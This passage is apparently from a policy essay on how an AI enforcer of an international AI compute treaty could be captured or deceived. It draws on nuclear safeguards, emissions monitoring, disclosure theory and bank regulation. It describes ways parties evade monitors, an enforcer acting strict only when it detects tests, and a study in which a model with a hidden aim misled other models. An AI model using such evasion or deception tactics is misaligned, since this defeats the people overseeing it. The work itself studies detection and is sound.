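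A regulator that keeps too much distance from industry also loses information. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that scholars condemn close relations between agencies and industry without asking what those relations produce. Industry often has information that nobody else has, and it shares more of it with a friendly regulator. Since 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration has run programmes that let airlines and their staff report safety problems without being punished, with exceptions for crimes and for problems disclosed because an inspection was coming. These programmes produced about 900,000 reports. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the same decades, although Reiss does not claim that the reports caused this.

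The same agency also provides the counterexample. In 2007, Southwest Airlines was flying planes that did not comply with a safety order, and some had fatigue cracks. An inspector had apparently raised the problem as early as 2003, but a senior colleague was close to the airline's managers, and agency staff warned the airline of upcoming inspections. At the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from oil and gas companies, investigators found that staff had accepted meals, drinks and lodging from the industry. Reiss concludes that whether closeness helps or harms is an empirical question that researchers have neglected.

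An airline doesn't want its planes to crash, so it shares the regulator's interest in learning about faults. A data centre owner who exceeds the cap by accident may likewise want help, and a promise of leniency could encourage them to report it. An owner who planned the breach would have no use for the promise unless they were about to be caught. An enforcer could therefore welcome voluntary reports of mistakes while refusing to rely on the same owner for proof of compliance.

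### Testing an enforcer for capture

Whatever rules the parties choose, the principal needs a way to tell whether the enforcer has come to favour those it monitors. Gujarat's unannounced checks are a good model. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets soon after the auditors did, and the auditors at plants under the old rules did not know that anyone would compare the readings. A principal could similarly repeat measurements of power use or chip efficiency at a random sample of sites the enforcer has cleared, keeping the list secret from both the owners and the enforcer.

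The auditors' figures were suspicious even before anybody rechecked them, because so many fell just below the legal limit. An enforcer's records might show a similar cluster of training runs just under 10^24 operations. The cluster alone would be weak evidence of false reporting, since honest owners would also plan runs to stay below the cap. Duflo and colleagues needed the second measurements to rule out similar innocent explanations.

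A principal can plant violations to test whether the enforcer notices them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman, in which a principal secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. The principal of an AI enforcer could build case files with known answers, or arrange for a cooperative owner to stage a harmless job that looks like forbidden training. The planted cases would have to be realistic, because an enforcer that can recognise them might be strict only when it is being tested.

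A third test compares the enforcer's findings across parties that supply more or less of its data. If it finds fewer breaches where the owners supply nearly all the data, it may be captured, it may lack evidence, or those owners may be more open because they have less to hide. Planted cases can separate these explanations if the enforcer gives probabilities instead of verdicts.

Suppose the principal assembles 100 files from sites where owners supply most of the data and 100 from sites where they supply little. Exactly half the files in each set involve breaches, and the enforcer knows this. A fresh copy of the enforcer judges each file, so no copy can adjust its answers to fit the others. If the enforcer is unbiased, the probabilities of breach it assigns should average about 50 percent in both sets, however poor the evidence. Weaker evidence moves individual answers closer to 50 percent,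 and with no evidence every answer would be 50 percent. A bias in the owners' favour would lower the average.

| Who supplies the data | Files | Average probability of a breach | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly others | 100 | 48% | ±6 points | 42–54% |
| Mostly the owner | 100 | 36% | ±6 points | 30–42% |

The margins assume that individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of an average of 100 answers is then 30/√100, or 3 points, and the usual margin is about twice that, or 6 points. Only the first set's result is consistent with no bias. The gap between the sets is 12 points, with a margin of about 8.5, so it is also unlikely to be due to chance. With only 16 files in each set, the margin on each average would be 15 points, and the average of 36 percent could have come from an unbiased enforcer.

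A low average shows that the enforcer trusts owners' data too much, but not why. The owners may have deceived it with a trick it hadn't seen before. To check, the principal could show the enforcer the correct answers and test it again on new files. If it corrected itself, its judgement was probably sound. If it still favoured owners at the sites where it depended on them most, that would look much more like capture.

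Human agencies are harder to test this way. Inspectors remember earlier cases, talk to one another and have limited time, while engineers could test an AI on thousands of files in an afternoon. Even if an AI were as easy to capture as an official, its principal could find out sooner, provided the treaty allowed the tests and somebody had files with reliable answers.

### Who writes the collection rules

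One objection is that states and firms powerful enough to capture an enforcer could also weaken its rules before it starts work. A government that expected to break the cap would be unlikely to agree to random inspections and planted violations. Wagner likewise suspects that industry would oppose some of the proposed reforms in Congress because it benefits from the present system.

Gujarat's experience after the experiment gives the objection some support. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the pollution control board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but put only the first two into practice, in 2015. In 2019 its officials were still reading the audit reports themselves, and nobody went back to the plants to remeasure. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence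 of existing auditors, may explain it. Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the Gujarat model but changed nothing, so plants there continued to certify their own compliance.

The automated part of Gujarat's system survived. Since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random, and neither the auditors nor the board can choose who visits which plant. Rechecks needed new money and staff every year, and they lapsed without being repealed. India has since extended random assignment to the whole country, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility. If the pattern holds elsewhere, negotiators who want strong rules should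 build as much as they can into the enforcer's software and pay for physical checks in advance.

Gujarat got strong rules largely because a court imposed the audits after farmers sued over polluted water, and later refused the industry's request to scrap them. A treaty between great powers would have no such court above it, but its parties, unlike Gujarat's factories, would fear what the others might do. A state that means to comply but fears its rival will cheat has good reason to accept intrusive rules that bind both. If both want to keep the option of cheating, they will probably agree on weak rules.

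If the rules for collecting evidence were weak, the monitored parties would have captured the negotiations that created the enforcer instead of the enforcer itself. Replacing officials with an AI would not help, because even a perfectly impartial AI would be applying rules that those parties had written to suit themselves. The AI could at least report how many breaches planted to test it had gone undetected under those rules, unless the parties had also negotiated away its right to disclose this.

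## Whether an enforcer can get evidence the monitored party does not control

Nuclear inspectors have worked for more than half a century on getting evidence that the inspected party does not control. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. The countries own the material, run the plants and can keep inspectors out. The IAEA's experience therefore gives a good idea of what an AI enforcer could learn with and without an owner's help.

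### How nuclear safeguards work

A country begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors compare each plant with its declared design, count and weigh containers, and take samples. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should hold 110 kg at the end of the year. If inspectors find only 108 kg, either the measurements were slightly off or somebody has taken 2 kg.

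Inspectors can't weigh everything every week, so they put seals on containers they have already measured and cameras where material could leave the building. As long as a seal is intact, the last measurement still holds. They call this unbroken record of the material's location "continuity of knowledge". If a seal breaks or a camera stops, they must measure again, and if somebody has moved the material in the meantime, they may not know where to look.

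The checks also have to be frequent. The IAEA aims to detect within a month that a country has diverted one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026).

All of this depends on what the country declares. Seals and cameras can show that a country has taken nothing from its declared stores, but they reveal nothing about a building it has never mentioned. Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s. It was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared uranium in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on several methods of enriching uranium, at sites they had never heard of and in buildings at Tuwaitha they had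 never entered. Information from a defector helped them know what to look for. In June 1991 one team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

A thousand copies of an AI checking Tuwaitha's accounts would also have found them in order. Iraq had deceived the IAEA, though there is little sign that it had captured the agency. But the IAEA already had the legal power to request special inspections elsewhere and had not used it to look for hidden sites, partly because it lacked leads and probably partly because it was in the habit of checking only what had been declared. An enforcer with that habit gives the monitored party some control over where it looks.

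The main remedy was the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium. The particles are hard to clean away, so they are close to independent evidence, but inspectors still have to enter the building to collect them.

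No country has to accept the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 but never brought it into force. It had been applying the protocol voluntarily, but stopped in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Iran since June 2025

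The IAEA's last estimate is that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent on 13 June 2025. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, a short step from 60. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock, and the IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg from what Iran had told them and the plants' past operating records. At 60 percent enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. That is more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA calls a significant quantity.

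Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. According to the IAEA (2025), its director general, Rafael Grossi, replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a monitored site.

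The day before the attacks, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but the bombing prevented the visit. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network targeted in the 2025 strikes.

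The IAEA might have learned of the plant much earlier if Iran had still been following modified Code 3.1, which requires a country to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version normally let a country wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran stopped applying the modified version in 2021, although the IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to do so. A treaty on AI would need a similarly early deadline for new data centres, so that inspectors have time to visit a site before a crisis.

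Inspections partly resumed in August 2025. By late February 2026, inspectors had made at least one visit to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but none to the bombed ones. The United States and Israel then attacked again, and the IAEA has since inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It has therefore lost continuity of knowledge over the material at the bombed sites. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not provide any information on the current amount, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium.

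Iran gives several reasons for refusing access. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In September its ambassador said the war made it impossible to admit inspectors safely (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*). Iran also fears that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, would use what inspectors learned to plan further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. In late November the head of its atomic energy organisation said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks (quoted in Rahman, 2026, *Iran's Nuclear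 Standoff*).

The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling". The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) says that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's fear of further attacks is reasonable, since its sites have been bombed in two successive years. But a country that wanted to hide its uranium could give the same reasons, so an outsider cannot tell from the refusal alone whether Iran is acting out of fear or hiding uranium.

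The same dispute could arise over data centres. Designers of AI verification have worked on ways to check a computation without exposing the model, data or code. Those methods would not hide a data centre's location, power lines or cooling equipment, which would interest a saboteur. Large data centres are easier to find than tunnels, so their owners would often reveal less. The owner of a small or underground site could make Iran's argument more convincingly.

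### Blindness reported openly

In Iran, the IAEA appears to lack evidence and know that it does, rather than to be captured. It lists what it cannot verify, including how many centrifuges Iran has and whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium. A captured agency might have kept issuing reassuring reports based on Iran's last declaration. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over a separate investigation into uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites.

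The rules make it easier for the IAEA to admit when it lacks evidence. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement with the agency, the board can act on a finding that inspectors are "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted, without proof that Iran diverted any. An enforcer that could only convict or acquit would have no good way to report a lack of evidence, and might acquit because it had no proof of guilt.

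Satellite pictures have filled only a little of the gap. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. It also saw activity at the bombed enrichment plants but could not confirm the purpose without going inside. Lederer (2026), in *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is at the Isfahan Site*, reports that Grossi believed most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was still at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained that the June report gave much less detail about the uranium's location than Grossi had given in interviews. The caution is defensible because a belief based on satellite pictures is not a verified finding, but an enforcer could publish both if it labelled them clearly.

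Old figures can also stay in use after the evidence for them is out of date. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) states that, according to the IAEA, Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg. The IAEA gives that figure only for 13 June 2025. This shorthand does little harm in a news report, but an AI enforcer that treated an owner's last declaration as current would be relying on the owner's word for the period without checks. It could avoid this by dating every figure and widening the margin of error for each month without a check.

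An enforcer with its own monitoring equipment can still be left without evidence if the monitored party holds the recordings. Crisis Group documents an earlier dispute in which Iran did not respond to requests for access to the IAEA's own equipment at Iranian sites. Grossi warned that this was seriously weakening the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. A data centre owner could likewise withhold readings from a meter that stored them on site. Sending the readings out immediately would at least protect them from later interference, and the enforcer would notice at once if they stopped.

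### Smokestacks and satellites

A reading that arrives on time can still be wrong. China offers a rare chance to check readings from monitors inside the monitored parties' plants against measurements those parties could not alter.

Chinese coal power plants have continuous monitors in their chimneys that measure sulphur dioxide. The government tightened its limits on the gas, with a deadline of July 2014. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings from plants in four provinces with satellite measurements of the gas in the air. After the deadline, the concentrations that the monitors reported fell by 13.9 percent, while the satellite measurements fell by about half as much on average.

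That difference does not prove that anyone cheated. A satellite measures gas from every source in an area, including factories and household stoves. If power plants emitted half the sulphur dioxide in an area and really cut their emissions by 13.9 percent, the satellite would show a fall of about 7 percent. Chimney monitors measure concentration, which a plant can lower by mixing in air without releasing less gas.

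Karplus and colleagues found that the two measures agreed less well in areas where the limits had tightened most, which is more suspicious because plants there had the most to gain from a false reading. Managers who could not meet the new limits may have altered or omitted data. Those areas may also have had more pollution from other sources, which could explain the weaker agreement. An enforcer can still use an imperfect outside measurement to decide where to send inspectors.

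Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened when China's central government automated city air monitors that local governments had run. They compared each city's readings just before and just after the switch. The air was unlikely to change suddenly on that day, but reported levels of coarse particles jumped by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier ones had been about 26 percent too low. The jump tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities.

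Automation therefore improved the evidence a great deal, which supports the view that machines will be harder to capture than officials. But the coal plants' monitors were automatic too. The important difference may be that the local governments being judged no longer reported the cities' data, while the coal plants still had the monitors in their own chimneys. Officials could still tamper with the city monitors. In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted officials who had blocked the monitors' air inlets with cotton.

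### What an enforcer could learn about a data centre

Computing leaves fewer traces than handling uranium or burning coal. Inspectors can find uranium particles years after the material is gone, but a finished training run leaves mainly an electricity bill, some logs and a file containing the model, which the owner can copy or hide.

Satellites and intelligence can show in broad terms how a country is investing in chips and power stations, but they do not reliably show the details of its computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore says that evidence a state collects alone is of limited use for enforcing rules about computing. The paper is optimistic about the next few years, but it says that nobody could verify limits on data centre computing if they took effect today.

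| Evidence | Does the enforcer need the owner's help? | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and power supply | No | That a large site exists, and its rough size | Available now |
| Chip production and sales | No, but it needs the chipmakers' help | How many chips an owner has bought | Needs a secure system for tracking chips |
| National intelligence | No | Potentially anything, but other parties cannot easily check it | Available now |
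| Whistleblowers | No, but it needs help from the owner's staff | Potentially anything the staff know | Could start soon |
| Interviews and inspections | Yes | The number of chips, and inconsistencies in the owner's account | Could start soon |
| Power meters and other sensors on site | Yes, to install them | How hard the chips are working | Unsolved technical problems |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Yes, to install them | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared job | Not yet ready |
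| Security features inside chips | Yes, and the enforcer must trust the chip | The most detailed record of what a chip did | Unsolved technical problems |

The sources that need no help from the owner mostly show what the owner has. Most sources that show what the owner is doing require the owner's consent. An AI could learn more from every source in the table, but better analysis would not move a source from one group to the other. This supports the view that the rules for collecting evidence matter most.

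### Counting chips and chip-hours

Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because an inspectorate can count them and few companies can make the best ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites may soon be able to train a model together. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that no one removes any.

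Chips could also help prove their location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with an answer that only its secret key can produce. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,500 km from the server. An owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer without extracting the key. With the key, another device near the server could answer for a chip that had been moved elsewhere. Existing chips may not protect their keys well enough to prevent this.

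An enforcer that knows where the chips are still has to find out what they are doing. One method, compute accounting, works much like the uranium accounts. The owner registers every job, the enforcer checks as many as it can, and the two then work out whether the unchecked chip time would have been enough for a forbidden run.

The chips in the earlier example had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and reached perhaps 40 percent of that in real work. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 28,900 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A site with 5,000 chips has 450,000 chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If the enforcer verifies 95 percent of them, 22,500 remain, which is too few for a forbidden run. But two such sites together would have 45,000 unverified chip-days, which is enough. The enforcer therefore has to add up the unverified time at every site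 that could take part.

The accounts also depend on the efficiency figure. If the enforcer accepted the owner's claim of 20 percent, it would believe that a forbidden run needed about 57,900 chip-days. It might then accept verifying 90 percent of the time at a single site, which would leave 45,000 chip-days unverified, even though the owner needed only 28,900. An enforcer could therefore count every chip correctly and still miss a forbidden run because it took the efficiency figure from the owner.

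The enforcer could check a registered job by rerunning part of it and comparing the results. It would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the owner's secrets, and nobody has built one for this purpose. Power readings would help show that the chips did no extra work, but they don't reliably show what kind of work the chips did, particularly if the owner is trying to disguise it.

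A simpler idea is to limit the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links within each group but only slow links to the outside. They could still answer customers' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but they could not easily exchange the large updates that training across many groups requires. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The limit would work better against very large training runs than for enforcing a cap as low as the draft treaty's. At 40 percent efficiency, a single group could reach 10^24 operations in about 226 days without communicating with other groups.

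### Combining weak sources

No single source has to be perfect if the enforcer can use several or keep looking. Suppose a source that the owner does not control, such as a whistleblower programme, has a 30 percent chance of detecting a breach each quarter. If the quarters are independent, its chance of detecting the breach within a year is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 percent.

The chances of detecting a breach in different quarters are often not independent, because whatever hid the breach in one quarter may still hide it in later ones. For example, an owner might have assigned the forbidden run to five loyal employees who will never talk. The table below keeps the average chance of detection in the first quarter at 30 percent but assumes that the source can never detect some of the breaches.

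| Breaches the source can never see | Quarterly chance of detecting the others | Detected within one year | Detected within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 76% | 99% |
| 25% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

If the source cannot detect half of all breaches, waiting longer hardly helps, but adding a second source might. Two sources like the one in the third row together detect 74 percent of breaches within a year if their blind spots are unrelated. If they have the same blind spots, they detect 50 percent, barely more than one source alone. Before paying for another source, an enforcer should therefore check whether the owner could defeat it in the same way as the existing sources.

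Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. Three are technical (security features in chips, taps on cables, and sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence). Combining the two groups makes sense because their weaknesses differ, but layers within the same group may share more weaknesses. A secret data centre could escape all the technical layers if its chips had no working security features and nobody had installed taps or sensors there. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, although intelligence agencies might still intercept its messages. Because the technical layers are not yet secure, an early treaty would depend heavily on the human ones.

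A source that is independent of the owner can still be biased. Much of the intelligence about one country's data centres would come from its rivals, which might exaggerate what they knew or share only what suited them.

Detection also has to come in time. The IAEA set itself a one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium because a country could quickly turn that material into a weapon. At 40 percent efficiency, 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^24 operations in about three days. If the 30 percent chance of detection built up evenly over a quarter, the source would have only about a 1 percent chance of catching the run before it ended. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips about 289 days, raising the chance to 68 percent. With 100,000 chips, an owner could finish the larger run in 29 days and cut the chance to about 11 percent, but a site that large would be much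 harder to hide from satellites.

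## Whether a monitored party can steer an AI by choosing what it sees

The owner of a data centre could try to steer an AI enforcer using only genuine readings, by choosing which ones to send. From a thousand readings, the owner could send the fifty that look best. Economists call this selective disclosure, and an inspector would find no forgery or false statement. People who think an AI enforcer would be easy to capture expect the tactic to work. People who think a capable AI would end its dependence on the parties it monitors expect it to notice what is missing and draw conclusions from that, and a famous result in economics supports them.

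### Why hiding evidence can fail

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a party with something to hide may reveal everything, a process economists call unravelling. According to the summary in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), this happens if the party can prove any true claim it makes. Smith explains the process in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* using students who can show or hide their grades, and the same steps apply to data centres.

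Suppose the enforcer rates each site from 0 to 1 according to how likely it is that the owner complied, and an owner's full records are equally likely to justify any rating in that range. At first, only owners whose records justify at least 0.9 show them. The silent owners then range from 0 to 0.9, so the enforcer gives each of them the average, 0.45. Every silent owner whose records justify more than 0.45 would now do better by showing them. Once they do, the average for the remaining silent owners falls to about 0.23, and those above 0.23 show their records too. This continues until only the owners with the worst possible records have nothing to gain by showing them. The starting point does not matter, because the owner with the best records in any silent group deserves more than the group's average.

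This requires no special access, but the enforcer must assume that a silent party is withholding something unfavorable. That may be easier for an AI than for an official, because designers can write the assumption into an AI's instructions, while an official might hesitate to tell a powerful company that its silence counts against it.

In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that even an unsophisticated, overly trusting judge can reach the right decision if parties with conflicting interests hold the evidence, because each will reveal what the other would prefer to hide. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a similar result for a jury that mistakes the evidence it hears for a random sample. If both litigants produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with all the facts. But a data centre owner's rivals can reveal what the owner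 hides only if they have evidence about the site, and the owner may hold nearly all of it.

### When the records might not exist

Unravelling also requires the enforcer to know that the owner has the records. In 1985 Ronald Dye considered the case where the owner may have none, perhaps because a logger failed, and cannot prove that it has none. An owner with unfavourable records can then stay silent, and the enforcer cannot tell it from an owner with no records.

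Let p be the chance that no records exist, and T the lowest rating that an owner with records would reveal. Silent owners are a mixture. Some have no records and deserve 0.5 on average, while others are hiding records that justify something between 0 and T. An owner exactly at T gains nothing either way, so T must equal the average rating that the silent owners deserve. With all ratings equally likely, this gives

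p(½ − T) = (1 − p)T²/2,

and the solution is T = √p/(1 + √p). If owners have records half the time, they hide the worst 41 percent of them. The enforcer knows this and gives every silent owner a rating of 0.41, which is too high for the owners who are hiding something and too low for those whose loggers failed. These errors cancel out, so the enforcer is not lenient on average.

A credulous enforcer would instead assume that silent owners are average and rate them 0.5. Every owner whose records justified a rating below 0.5 would then hide those records. The table compares the two enforcers when the true average rating is 0.50.

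| Chance that an owner has records | Records hidden from a sceptical enforcer | Sceptical enforcer's average rating | Records hidden from a credulous enforcer | Credulous enforcer's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worst 41% | 0.50 | Worst 50% | 0.56 |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 0.50 | Worst 50% | 0.61 |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 0.50 | Worst 50% | 0.62 |

A treaty that made owners keep records would therefore leave a sceptical enforcer with less to guess about. But it would make a credulous enforcer more lenient, because owners would have more unfavourable records to withhold and the enforcer doesn't question why records are missing.

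The records also have to be very reliable. Because of the square root in the formula, cutting the hidden share tenfold requires making missing records about a hundred times rarer. With one logger that fails 1 percent of the time, owners can hide the worst 9 percent of cases. With two loggers that fail independently, both would fail only once in 10,000 times, and the hidden share would drop to 1 percent. The treaty could also treat missing records as a breach whatever the reason. Owners could then no longer use a broken logger as an excuse, but the treaty would punish about ten of every 1,000 honest sites with one logger each because their loggers broke.

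Evidence also needs reliable dates. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) considers a party that cannot prove how old its evidence is. In the equilibria it describes, the party shows good evidence at once and releases bad evidence later, in bursts. For an enforcer that has to stop a forbidden training run before it finishes, a late disclosure may be no more useful than none. A secure clock in each meter would at least show how long the owner had withheld a reading.

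Owners may also have an innocent reason for silence, since their records could reveal trade secrets. Suppose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and showing the records harms an owner as much as losing 0.1 from its rating. An owner at the threshold T is indifferent between showing its records, which leaves it with T − 0.1, and staying silent, which gives it the silent owners' average of T/2. T is therefore 0.2, and the lowest-rated 20 percent of owners stay silent. Methods of checking records without exposing secrets would reduce the harm from disclosure, so silence would become stronger evidence of a bad record.

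Firms hide less than the simplest models predict. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, found that managers' voluntary earnings forecasts contain a good deal of bad news, which those models rule out. They attribute this to disclosure costs that vary between firms and that outsiders cannot observe. Smith mentions other possible reasons, including wanting a reputation for openness and fearing lawsuits. An enforcer could create a similar fear by penalising owners whose hidden records are later discovered.

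### Yes-or-no decisions

An enforcer may only have to decide whether to clear a site, which gives owners another chance to withhold information. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies judges with only a few possible decisions and finds that unravelling can stop early.

For example, suppose the enforcer clears any site that it rates at 0.6 or more. Every owner whose records justify a rating of at least 0.2 proves only that. These owners average 0.6, so the enforcer clears them all. Owners above 0.6 could prove more, but they have no reason to because the enforcer clears them anyway. As a result, it clears 80 percent of sites, while with full records it would clear only 40 percent. The enforcer could prevent this by announcing that it will clear only owners who prove a rating of at least 0.6. Owners above that level would then have to show their better evidence, which would let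 the enforcer distinguish them from the owners below it.

### Choosing the test

A monitored party may also influence what evidence exists. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed a party that designs a test, must report the result honestly, and faces a judge who knows exactly how the test works. Their example was a prosecutor choosing how to investigate a suspect, but the analysis applies equally to firms.

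Suppose 30 of every 100 firms comply with a rule, and the enforcer clears a firm when it is at least 50 percent confident that the firm complies. Without a test, it is 30 percent confident in each firm and clears none, while a perfect test would lead it to clear the 30 that comply. The test that gets the most firms cleared passes all 30 compliant firms and 30 of the 70 violators. Half of the firms that pass comply, so the enforcer is 50 percent confident in each and clears all 60. A firm that can commit to this test in advance has a 60 percent chance of being cleared.

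The test does not make the enforcer more accurate, because it makes 30 mistakes either way. Without the test, the enforcer refuses to clear the 30 compliant firms, whereas with it the enforcer clears 30 violators, so all of its mistakes now favour the firms. Better reasoning would not help, because the enforcer in this example already reasons perfectly.

Comparing the enforcer's stated probabilities with actual compliance rates would not reveal the problem either. The enforcer assigns each firm that passes a 50 percent chance of being compliant, and half of those firms do comply. The principal would have to look at the enforcer's decisions, or at who designed the test.

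The enforcer can let far fewer violators through by demanding more confidence. If it required 75 percent, the firms' best test would let through only 10 violators, and at 90 percent about three. The enforcer could also choose the test itself or add one of its own. The example assumes that firms can tune a test's error rates precisely and that the enforcer has no other evidence, so real firms would rarely do as well as this. The example still supports the view that the rules for collecting evidence matter more than the enforcer's intelligence.

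### Banks that estimated their own risk

German bank regulation is a close human precedent for an AI that applies a fixed rule to figures from the parties it judges. In 2007 Germany introduced Basel II, an international standard for how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. It let large banks base their requirements on their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. A bank needed less capital if its estimates were lower. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models first, but many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

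Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's default estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared these banks' estimates of the same corporate borrower's risk in the same year. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not, which reduced the requirements by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

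The estimates were also lower than the default rates that followed. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the rule had used actual default rates, the requirement for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher. The banks seem to have known the loans were risky, since they charged higher interest on them than on loans outside the new rule.

The errors favoured the banks, especially where they had most to gain, whereas honest errors would have gone in both directions. The gap was largest for companies with a low risk of default, where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower estimates than other banks for the same company. The pattern appeared in every year until the data ended in 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery.

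Yet the researchers found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans when those loans came under the new rule. For loans made in the year after the reform, however, the estimates fell short of actual default rates by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. Banks may have favoured borrowers whose risks the models missed, or left unfavourable impressions out of the data, and they could have done either without falsifying a number.

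This is the clearest evidence that the parties supplying a rule's inputs can bias its results for years. It does not show that the supervisors came to sympathise with the banks, and an AI applying the same formula would have produced the same requirements. An AI free to question the inputs might have done better by comparing the estimates with later defaults or with the interest rates that banks charged. Similarly, an AI enforcer could compare the chip efficiency that a data centre owner reports with the figure the owner uses when setting prices or deciding how many chips to buy.

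### AI judges with one interested adviser

Several recent experiments measure how well language models judge when their adviser has a stake in the answer. Accuracy alone does not reveal capture. If the adviser is right half the time, a judge that always agrees with the adviser will score 50 percent, and so will a judge that tosses a coin, though only the first favours the adviser.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, both good and bad advice on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best genuine offer from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that repaired a security flaw. The advice came from another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and a hidden aim of either helping or misleading them.

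Without advice, the models succeeded on about 71 percent of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91 percent, and misleading advice lowered it to about 31 percent. Random confusion could not have produced both changes, so the models were following the adviser. The effect varied a great deal. Misleading advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points on the websites but by only 10 on the code. Success without advice did not reliably predict success with misleading advice.

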